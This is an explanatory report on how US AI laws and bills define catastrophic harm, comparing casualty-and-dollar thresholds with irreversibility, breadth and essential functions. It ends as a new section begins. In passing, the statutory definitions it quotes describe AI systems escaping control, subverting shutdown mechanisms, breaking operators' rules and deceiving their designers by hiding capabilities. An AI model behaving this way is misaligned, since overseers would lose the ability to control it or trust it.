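# Irreversibility, number of people affected and damage to essential functions as measures of AI harm in law

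## How AI laws define catastrophe, and three other ways to measure harm

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence models deal mostly with harms that have not happened yet. A legislature that wants AI companies to prepare for a catastrophe, or to report one, has to define catastrophe. Part of that definition, the severity criterion, sets how bad a harm must be before a duty, a report or a penalty applies. The American state laws on these models use a casualty-and-dollar threshold, which is a number of people killed or injured, or an amount of money. Other drafters have rated harm by whether anyone can undo it, by how many people it reaches even if nobody gets hurt, or by the damage it does to services a society depends on. One US Senate bill names civil liberties and economic competition.

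How exact a severity criterion has to be depends on what it is used for. If an agency uses it to choose models for a testing programme, a loose phrase is acceptable, since the worst result is an unnecessary test. A duty to manage risk needs a more exact criterion, because engineers have to forecast the harm. Reporting duties have deadlines of days or hours, so somebody must be able to tell from early and incomplete figures whether the harm is severe enough to report. A phrase that is exact enough for the testing programme may be too vague to decide a fine or a damages award, because a company can fairly insist on knowing in advance which harms the criterion covers.

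### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to enact a statute specifically for frontier AI. The act has been in force since January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its severity criterion is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk". The full definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute.

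A risk must meet every part of the definition. It must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.

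Several of the law's duties and protections depend on this definition. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The law protects staff who assess such risks if they warn the authorities of a catastrophic one. The civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies to failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the company's own plan, but not to the catastrophe itself.

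Amendments in March 2026 changed the definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which now has the same substance and nearly the same wording as California's. The New York State Senate's online code lists January 1, 2027, as the effective date. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, repeats the definition with a few changes.

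| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Introduced in the House July 23, 2026 |
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Same | Same |
| Property | More than $1 billion, share values excluded | Same | Same |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same | Help not publicly available; adds cyber weapons |
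| Stolen model weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt | Same | Reportable without injury |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation, with each day a new violation |

The federal bill has six sponsors, three from each party. It was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

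If Congress passed the bill, the fifty-person threshold would have more legal consequences than it does in either state. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Those assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk that came true, so the same definition would also affect their liability.

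### A harm outside the definition

A hypothetical case shows what the formula leaves out. Suppose a state welfare agency hands its eligibility checks to a frontier model, and the model misinterprets a rule change. The error causes no deaths or property damage, but two million people who qualify for a benefit receive nothing for a month. The agency then finds the error, resumes the payments and pays the missed benefits.

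There are no casualties. It is less clear whether the financial loss meets the threshold, because the statutes cover intangible property and a lawyer could argue that a wrongly withheld payment is lost property. On that argument, whether leaving two million households without income counts as a catastrophe would depend on the size of the benefit. If each household is owed $400 a month, one month's loss is $800 million, which is below the threshold. At $600 it is $1.2 billion, which is above it, at least until the households receive their back payments.

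Even the larger sum would not be enough under SB 53, because misreading a rule is neither help with a weapon nor a cyberattack nor a crime, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The developer would not have to plan for such an error or report it to the Office of Emergency Services. An employee who had seen it coming could not invoke SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, assessors would weigh the model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk. Faster decisions on benefit claims would presumably count among the anticipated benefits. Two million wrongful refusals would not count as catastrophic risk, so they would be left out unless the assessor subtracted ordinary harms from the benefits.

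The list of conduct limits the definition as much as the numerical thresholds do. If a model mistakenly gave a hospital system wrong doses and killed sixty patients, the deaths would meet the fifty-person threshold but still fall outside the definition, because a careless mistake is not murder. A legislature that replaced the death and dollar thresholds with another measure of severity, but kept the list unchanged, would therefore still miss the welfare case.

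### Permanence, breadth and essential functions

The alternatives come down to three measures, and the welfare case gives a different reading on each.

The permanence of a harm depends on whether anyone can restore what existed before it, how fully, and how soon. Irreversible harm is the extreme case. In the welfare case, back payments restore the money but not a tenancy that a family lost in the third week, so the assessment depends on whether it covers only the missed payments or also their effects on the family. It also depends on timing, because on the second day nobody knows whether the repair will take a week or a year.

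Breadth is the number of people a harm reaches, whether or not any of them is physically injured. Its great practical advantage is that the agency could get the number from its own records almost at once. But a headcount doesn't measure how much each person lost. Misspelling two million people's names in a letter would count the same as any other harm to two million people, so a law that counts heads also has to state what each person must have suffered.

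An essential function is a service or institution whose failure harms society at large, such as power, payments, hospitals or public administration. Statutes often protect these functions by covering critical infrastructure, meaning the systems and assets that the statute lists or defines as necessary for them. Paying benefits is part of public administration. In the welfare case, the office kept working and issued its decisions on time, but the decisions were wrong. A drafter has to decide whether a function fails only when it stops or also when it produces the wrong result.

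Permanence and breadth both have a precedent outside AI law in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles set out what companies should do about their effects on people's rights, and the commentary to Principle 14 lists scale, scope and irremediable character as measures of severity. A 2012 guide from the UN human rights office defines scale as the gravity of the effect, scope as the number of people affected, and irremediable character as any limit on restoring those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before. Scope is the same measure as breadth. Irremediable character is close to permanence, but it concerns restoring people, while a statute might be concerned with restoring a computer network. The Principles have no measure for damage to essential functions because they deal with harm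 to people's rights, not with the working of institutions as such.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not binding, and companies use severity under them mainly to decide which problems to address first. Principle 24 advises a firm that cannot address everything at once to start with the most severe effects, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. A firm can rank wrongful evictions above late letters without deciding how many evictions make a catastrophe. A statute with a reporting duty does need a cut-off, and the Principles give no guidance on where to set it.

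### "And", "or" and "taking into account"

The effect of a criterion such as irreversibility depends on how a drafter joins it to the rest of a definition. An added condition must be met along with the others, so it narrows the definition, as in "serious and irreversible harm". An alternative condition is enough by itself, so it widens the definition, as in "deaths, or irreversible harm". A weighing factor informs a judgement but doesn't decide it, as when an official must consider how many people a harm reached and how long it lasted.

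Adding irreversibility to a casualty-and-dollar threshold can make a law laxer or stricter. The law can't cover more harms than the threshold alone would if a harm must meet both criteria, and it can't cover fewer if either is enough. Requiring both doesn't change which deaths count, because every death is irreversible. It excludes only injuries that heal and replaceable property.

The state laws already use all three roles. The thresholds of fifty people and a billion dollars are alternatives. The single-incident requirement and the list of conduct are added conditions. Severity is a weighing factor when a California or New York court bases a penalty on how serious the violation was, and when New York's oversight office decides whether to pass an incident report to another agency.

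The outcome of the welfare case depends almost entirely on which role the law gives these measures. If the law covers only harm that is serious and irreversible, the agency's repayment excludes most of the two million people, leaving only the families who lost something in the missing month that money could not replace. If affecting a million people is enough by itself, the law covers the case from the first day. If the number of people affected and irreversibility are only factors, whoever weighs them decides the outcome and can take proper account of a harm that is moderate for each person but enormous in total. However, the developer cannot know the decision beforehand, and two officials might decide differently.

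### Why drafters chose deaths and dollars

The drafters of SB 53 knew about other kinds of harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing days before the bill passed, discusses labor-market disruption, market concentration, privacy and the failure of sectors that rely on the same few models. It calls the possible consequences for inequality, democracy and human rights "profound". The bill's definition covers none of these as such, which the analysis attributes to the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. The group recommended that lawmakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that AI models add to that of older technology such as search engines. The committee defended each item on the list of conduct as something that used to require an expert. Wrongful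 refusals of benefits would be hard to include on that basis, because an agency could issue millions of them with ordinary software.

The drafters also needed agreement, and a clause on democracy or inequality would have been hard to add during the negotiations. According to the committee, they dropped independent audits to meet opponents' objections, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Even then, two industry groups opposed the bill and three more wanted further changes, though Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, supported it. New York and the sponsors of the federal bill have since copied the resulting definition.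 Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the federal bill's lead sponsor, promised developers "clear rules of the road".

Numerical thresholds work well after an event, when a coroner can count the dead and an insurer can estimate the damage, though perhaps not within 72 hours. But most of the duties apply before any event, when the company must judge whether a risk of fifty casualties is "foreseeable and material". The definition specifies how much harm counts but not how likely it must be, so a developer that puts the chance of such an incident at one in a thousand cannot tell from it whether the risk qualifies.

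The figures are also hard to change. California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, but only those that determine who is regulated. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. The federal bill would let officials raise its computing and spending thresholds to account for inflation and other factors, but the billion-dollar figure would stay the same. Only New York's oversight office is invited to recommend changes to its state's whole act, in yearly reports starting in 2028.

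The argument for keeping frontier laws narrow is perhaps the best one. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong to a separate layer of law. Colorado's statute on automated decisions, Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decision-making all govern how people use a system, while frontier laws govern how companies build one. Maldonado argues that if the frontier category becomes a catch-all, it stops being a special regime for exceptional risks. This seems at least half right in the welfare case. The agency chose to hand over the checks and could have tested them first, so a law aimed at the agency would address the mistake more directly than one aimed at the model's developer.

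But the argument holds only if the other layer exists and serves a comparable function. A claimant's right to appeal is valuable, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the government within days that two million payments have stopped. The federal bill would also limit the states' freedom to fill the gap. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would override state laws that place new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, while leaving consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. States therefore probably couldn't require frontier developers to report harms based on how many people they affect.

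Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue against the narrow view in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their own first draft, in November 2024, had taken that view, defining intolerable risk through dangerous capabilities that malicious users could exploit. After two rounds of consultation, the group, at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that the most likely insidious harm was cumulative, with many systems in critical domains each discriminating a little or displacing some workers, and large effects combined. The single-incident condition excludes such harm because it prevents aggregation, which means adding up related small harms and judging them as one. It also excludes a standing condition, which is a continuing low-level harm across a large population with no distinct start or end.

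The alternative definition from Raman and colleagues shows why legislators hesitated. It defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to, among other things, public safety and human rights, and it includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They wrote it for companies and governments that are still working out their own thresholds, and they decline to draw red lines themselves. The definition is a reasonable guide to what those discussions should cover, but if a law used it as the trigger for a legal duty, an attorney general would have to prove in court that a change in social norms was unwelcome, and to whom.

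## A Senate bill that names civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets

On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a federal bill that defines harm very differently. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, covers AI systems that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold California uses. The Department of Energy would test these systems for the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines to include harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. The bill sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

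### Six kinds of adverse incident

An incident relating to an AI system counts as adverse if it involves any of the following:

1. a loss-of-control scenario, for which the bill lists seven forms, among them breaking operators' rules, acting beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism;
2. a risk that a hostile state, a designated foreign terrorist group or some other enemy of the US government will weaponize the system;
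3. a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, a term the bill borrows from a 2001 statute;
4. "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
5. scheming behavior, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do;
6. an attempt to carry out any of the above.

Any one of these conditions is enough. Only the fourth, the erosion clause, grades the harm. The others apply however small the harm is, except for a catch-all for unpredictable behavior that is "harmful to humanity". On a literal reading, a model that ignores an operator's rule about the length of its answers creates a loss-of-control scenario, because it has deviated from the operator's rules. The welfare case would probably qualify too, because a model that misreads a rule change isn't following its operator's rules.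 On that reading, the bill covers the two million wrongful refusals but would also cover a single one, regardless of how many people lost money or for how long.

The erosion clause sets its level of severity only with the word "significant". The bill defines neither that word nor "erosion", and it gives no number, period or region for measuring the erosion. The clause is stricter than the neighboring clauses in one respect, because it requires actual or attempted erosion of civil liberties, competition or labor markets, whereas a risk of weaponization or a threat to infrastructure is enough. The word "incident" also fits erosion poorly, because it implies an event with a date, and a slow loss of privacy or bargaining power is an ongoing condition.

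The erosion clause joins civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets with "and". Read literally, it requires harm to all three, so an AI system that wiped out half the country's office jobs would not qualify unless it also eroded civil liberties and competition. The drafters wrote "or" elsewhere in the same list, as in "safety or reliability", which suggests they knew the difference. But "and" can also join alternatives, as when a warning about the loss of homes and farms covers the loss of either. The bill's opening statement lists the three subjects as separate risks, and almost nothing could satisfy the clause if it required all three. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court split six to three over a comparable "and" in a law on which drug offenders may escape a minimum sentence. The majority thought the grammar allowed both readings and decided by context.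 A court taking that approach would probably treat the three subjects as alternatives, though developers could not be sure of it.

A looser version of the same idea appears later in the bill. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy must send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan must evaluate the potential of tested systems to "threaten economic competition (including in labor markets)" and to "undermine civil liberties". This wording omits "significant" and gives each subject its own verb, so it can't be read as requiring a system to do both. "Potential" and "threaten" also refer to possible future harm, so they suit a test before release better than "erosion" does.

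The parenthesis, however, makes the labor question one about competition, which in a labor market means employers competing for workers. A town with one employer has little of it even when everyone has a job, and employers in an industry can lay off half their staff and still compete for the rest. The opening statement introduces another subject, "economic competitiveness", which usually means a country's ability to compete with other countries for sales. An official choosing tests would have to decide which of these Congress meant.

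### What the definition triggers

Every duty in S. 2938 applies whether or not an adverse AI incident has occurred. Developers must take part in the Energy Department's programme and hand over materials on request, which may include code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting these requirements. The programme tests the system for the likelihood of adverse incidents, gives the developer a formal report, and supplies the evidence for the plan to Congress. The Secretary updates that plan at least once a year, and the programme expires after seven years unless Congress renews it.

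The bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, for failing to take part or for deploying a model unlawfully. A developer that complied, released its model and then caused a significant erosion of civil liberties would owe nothing under the bill.

A bad test result also doesn't block a release, although some press accounts suggested it would. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on deployment until a model meets "required safety criteria", and Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval". The bill contains no such criteria and no approval step. However, it doesn't define when a developer has finished taking part, so a Secretary who kept asking for documents could perhaps hold a model back. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) makes the related criticism that the duty to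 provide information, with its penalty, is a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation.

The erosion clause's loose wording does little harm while the clause only guides testing and cannot lead to a suspension order, unlike a finding under the FRONTIER Act. The wording may matter more later, because the plan must recommend standards and licensing requirements based on the test results. If Congress made the clause a condition for a licence, developers, and perhaps courts, could fairly ask what it meant.

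The bill doesn't require the Energy Department to define "significant", so the Department would in practice decide what the word means by choosing which tests to run. The Secretary may propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system", but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Because the testing is classified, outsiders might never learn how the Department interpreted the clause.

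### Erosion from what baseline?

To measure erosion, the Department would need something to count, a baseline to compare the count with, and a way to attribute the difference to one AI system.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how many job losses are attributed to a model. Suppose a region has 100,000 call-center workers, and their number has been falling by 2,000 a year as companies adopt older kinds of software. A developer releases a new model, and over the next year the number falls by 5,000. The loss is 5,000 jobs compared with the level before the release, but 3,000 compared with the existing trend. If rival developers already sell models that are nearly as good, and 4,800 of the jobs would have been lost even without the new model, its own contribution is 200.

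Each of those figures is correct for its baseline. The bill's reference to incidents "for a given advanced AI system" seems to favor the smallest. But that baseline would excuse every developer in a crowded market, since each could show that its customers would otherwise have bought from a competitor. Marginal risk, the idea behind California's list of conduct, has the same weakness when several companies release similar models within months of each other. Assessing the combined effects of all the tested systems would address this problem, and the yearly plan might be a good place for the Secretary to do it.

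The Department has 90 days to set up the programme and 360 days to deliver the first plan, so the plan could be based on about nine months of testing. Changes in competition or employment would hardly show in that time, and attributing them to one model would take longer.

### Competition

Competition is the easiest of the three subjects to measure because judges and economists have worked on the problem for more than a century. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company from acquiring another where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". "Substantially" is no more exact than "significant", and Congress never set a numerical threshold for it, so courts and the two federal antitrust agencies developed a method for applying it.

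Antitrust agencies begin by defining a market as a group of products whose price a single seller of all of them could profitably raise by a small amount, often 5 percent. Then they measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, their joint share of 30 percent contributes 900 instead of 500, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400.

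Under the merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, and that the Trump administration kept in 2025, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The merger in the example easily exceeds both figures, and it would also have exceeded the 2010 thresholds of 2,500 and 200. The companies may still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that new competitors could enter quickly. The agencies can revise the thresholds without going back to Congress, and a judge can depart from them when the facts require.

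The words "may be" also matter for S. 2938. Under merger law, courts and regulators regularly judge effects on competition before they occur, so assessing a model's effect on competition before its release isn't absurd.

Unlike a model's release, a merger makes a known change in who owns what. Suppose a new model comes out, the smallest of the same four firms closes, and all its customers go to the leader. The shares are now 50, 30 and 20 percent and the index is 3,800, a rise of 800, twice the rise from the merger. The index is the same whether competition has eroded or the leader has used the model to offer something better, which antitrust law generally regards as the point of competition. Even to forecast the shares, the Department would need to know who will buy the model, at what price and on what terms. Those facts aren't in the code, data or weights that the bill gives as examples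 of what developers must provide.

The Department could measure a model's conduct in laboratory tests. It could have copies of the model set prices for rival shops in a simulated market and see whether prices settle above the competitive level, as economists already do in similar experiments. The Department could also have the model act as a shopping assistant and count how often it steers buyers to its developer's own products. The results would be useful evidence of a potential to "threaten economic competition", but they would not measure an erosion of competition, which depends on how many shops use the model.

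### Civil liberties

The erosion clause doesn't make clear whose conduct can erode civil liberties. In American constitutional law, civil liberties are mostly limits on government. The First Amendment stops a city from banning a march, but not a private company from deleting posts about it. On that reading, the clause would cover only incidents in which a police force or other public body uses a model. But the clause requires only an incident "relating to" an AI system, so a wider reading might include a landlord who screens tenants' messages, or a developer that gives users' conversations to the police without being asked. Federal policy on cyber incidents had already used the phrase "civil liberties", also without defining it.

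The baseline is equally unsettled. Suppose a city has 1,000 street cameras and enough officers to watch 20 feeds at a time, then buys a model that monitors all 1,000 and can pick out a named person. No law has changed, and a court may well uphold the practice. Nothing has eroded if the baseline is people's legal rights, but if it is the privacy they had because watching them was expensive, that privacy has eroded, since the city now watches fifty times as many feeds. Official statistics might miss this kind of change. The federal courts publish a yearly count of wiretap orders, but that count would stay the same if a model let investigators go through every recorded call instead of sampling a few.

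Before release, a tester could measure how reliably a model recognizes faces, or how often it refuses to compile a list of a mayor's critics from their posts. These tests show what the model makes possible, but how much liberty people lose depends on who buys it, under what rules, and whether a court intervenes. Testers might also disagree about which results are bad. A model that refuses to write an anonymous leaflet about a local official may be preventing harassment or obstructing political speech, and testers can't tell which from the refusal rate alone.

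### Labor markets

Employers have been replacing workers with machines for over two centuries, and economists usually count some of this as a sign that a labor market is working, since people move to jobs where they produce more. A fall in employment in one occupation therefore isn't enough to count as erosion. The bill doesn't define "healthy," the word that has to separate the ordinary cases from the bad ones. Unemployment, wages and the time laid-off workers take to find new jobs are all plausible measures, but they can give different results. If AI displaced typists who soon found other work at 20 percent less pay, unemployment would barely change, but wage data would show a loss. Time to re-employment, taken together with the new wage, looks like the best way to tell erosion from ordinary turnover, though it takes many months to observe.

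The significance of job losses also depends on what they are compared with. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) gave an estimate of 85,000 job cuts due to AI so far that year. That is about 5 percent of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in a typical month of 2024. The loss seems small for the country, but it would be significant for a single trade or city if most of the 85,000 had worked there.

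A test before release could show which of a bookkeeper's tasks a model can complete, how well and at what cost. This measures exposure, meaning how much of a job the model can do. Employers then decide whether to cut bookkeepers or have each one serve more clients, and a laboratory cannot observe that decision.

Measuring effects after release is more promising, and a later Senate draft contains a method. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, titled it *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*, abbreviated TRUMP AMERICA AI. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, every publicly traded company and federal agency would tell the Department of Labor how many people it had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies it had decided not to fill. The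 Secretary of Labor could extend this duty to large private companies. The Department would publish the figures within 60 days of the quarter's end, so the effects of a model released on January 2 could start to appear by May 30. Failing to report could cost a company up to $1 million per violation.

This would give the Energy Department a baseline it otherwise lacks, but the baseline would have gaps. The employer judges whether a layoff was "due, in whole or in part" to AI, and may have reasons to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or to hide AI's role in others. Employers don't have to name the model, so no one could tell from the figures which developer's system caused the losses. They have to report pay cuts for people who keep their jobs only if the Secretary asks. The draft also leaves Congress, or whoever reads the figures, to decide how many layoffs make a labor market unhealthy.

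### The sponsors' reasons and the response

In the press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley said that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and "labor protections" come second to AI. Blumenthal wanted a federal body to examine models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither sponsor mentioned economic competition. Labor protections are also not quite the same as the labor markets named in the erosion clause, since wage and safety rules can stay in place while jobs disappear. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) quotes a memo that gives only loss of control and weaponization as examples of adverse incidents.

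Supporters outside Congress mostly wrote about those same two dangers. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as testing for weaponization and loss-of-control risks, although the group's president, Brad Carson, said that federal oversight should safeguard "our workforce". MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity's survival, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) for focusing on loss of control, weaponization, critical infrastructure and scheming, but did not mention the erosion clause.

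MIRI's main complaint was that developers need not disclose anything before they train a system or use it in-house. The bill partly addresses this. Its definition of a covered developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Secretary could arguably ask for information at that stage. But the ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives outsiders access. This gap matters especially for competition, because a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to undercut every rival in some other business without deploying it in the bill's sense.

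The most detailed criticism concerns Blackburn's draft, which repeats S. 2938's definition word for word and copies its testing programme and its fine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that the programme duplicates the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests models by voluntary agreement. It adds that the Energy Department would have 90 days to build the programme with no new money. The think tank also argues that a government store of model weights would become a prime target for theft by foreign intelligence services, and counts 159 successful cyber intrusions at the Department between 2010 and 2014.

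That last objection is stronger for some of the six items than for others. Testers looking for scheming may learn a good deal from a model's weights, but the weights are close to useless for assessing the model's effect on wages or market shares. The erosion clause therefore gives the Department little reason to hold them.

Neither the Foundation for American Innovation nor the supporters discussed the erosion clause, perhaps because no fine depends on it. The clause has still had some influence. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a summary from Blackburn's office lists "erosion of civil liberties" among the risks that the testing programme would address, but leaves out competition and labor markets.

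### Status in late 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action since. Blackburn's text, the closest thing to a successor, came out as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes it as a proposed national standard of nearly 300 pages. The adverse-incident definition now appears alongside much more contentious proposals, including the repeal of online platforms' protection from liability for what users post.

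In September 2026, warnings from current and former employees of AI companies revived congressional interest. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leadership asking for a vote. In their letter, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

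By then, Senate leaders were working on a different bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing. Thune is the majority leader, and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, where S. 2938 has been waiting. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that negotiators were discussing whether to require companies to design safe AI products, with a role for the federal courts. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

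In October, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a separate framework. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as addressing "catastrophic" risks. If S. 2938 lapses with this Congress, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

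## US definitions built on critical infrastructure and government functions

The erosion clause in S. 2938 is more open-ended than a count of deaths, but federal officials have worked with equally open-ended terms for years. Under American law and policy, they already rate disasters, cyberattacks and breaches of government data by their effects on the economy, government functions, civil liberties or public confidence. Two AI proposals, one from the Senate and one from an advocacy group, use similar words for very different purposes.

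### Disasters

Congress defined a "catastrophic incident" in 2006, when it rewrote federal emergency management law after Hurricane Katrina. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the term means a natural disaster, act of terrorism or other man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage, or disruption severely affecting the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, "national morale, or government functions" in an area. Casualties are not required, so a disaster that killed nobody but stopped a state government from working could qualify. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, an unofficial online copy, has the same wording in a release of the Code from the current Congress.

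No official has to declare a catastrophic incident, and the definition sets no deadline. Most federal disaster aid depends instead on the President declaring an "emergency" or a "major disaster", which are defined separately. The definition of a catastrophic incident is mainly used for planning. It describes the worst events for which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must prepare, for instance by setting up a Surge Capacity Force of federal employees who normally do other jobs. Officials may also send that force to smaller disasters, so they don't first have to decide whether a flood, for example, is "extraordinary".

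A 2022 law on global catastrophic risk, now also in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, reuses the definition and adds examples. These include an incident with a sustained national impact over a prolonged period, which brings in permanence, and an incident that may quickly exceed the resources of state, local and private responders. The second example measures harm relative to responders' capacity, so the same flood could be catastrophic in a poor rural county but manageable in Houston.

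The 2022 law lists emerging technologies as a source of catastrophic threats, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its main requirement is that the Secretary of Homeland Security send Congress an assessment every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, the assessment must include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. California's definition, by contrast, does not specify a likelihood. PolicyRisk still listed the 2022 definitions in its update of September 22, 2026.

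### Cyberattacks

The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41, defines a "significant cyber incident" as one likely to do "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public health and safety, civil liberties, or the confidence of the American public. The directive allows harm from related incidents to be counted together, whereas the state AI laws require the harm to come from a single incident.

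"Demonstrable" means only that someone could show the harm, and it sets no minimum amount. The requirement therefore excludes little when the harm is to public confidence, since a poll might show a two-point drop after any negative news story.

The directive names no official who must decide whether an incident is significant. That decision matters most when officials consider forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that runs the response. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing body of agencies. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the President's cybersecurity coordinator chairs the Cyber Response Group. Two or more of the agencies that usually take part in that group can also request a team.

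A team is mandatory only when a significant incident affects infrastructure companies that the Secretary of Homeland Security has already identified as ones where an attack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. This makes the open definition easier to use, because officials decide in advance which companies matter most and can check the victim against a list when an attack happens.

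The directive requires the first agency that learns of an incident to notify the others "rapidly", but it sets no deadline in hours. In a significant incident, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads technical help to the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. Each agency keeps its existing powers. The directive imposes no new duty on a company under attack, and the government generally defers to the company on whether to notify other companies and the public.

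The directive appears to still be in force, but its future is less certain. President Trump's executive order on resilience left it out of a review of response policies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The White House later planned to re-examine it as part of a new cyber strategy, DiMolfetta reports in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*.

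### Breaches of government data

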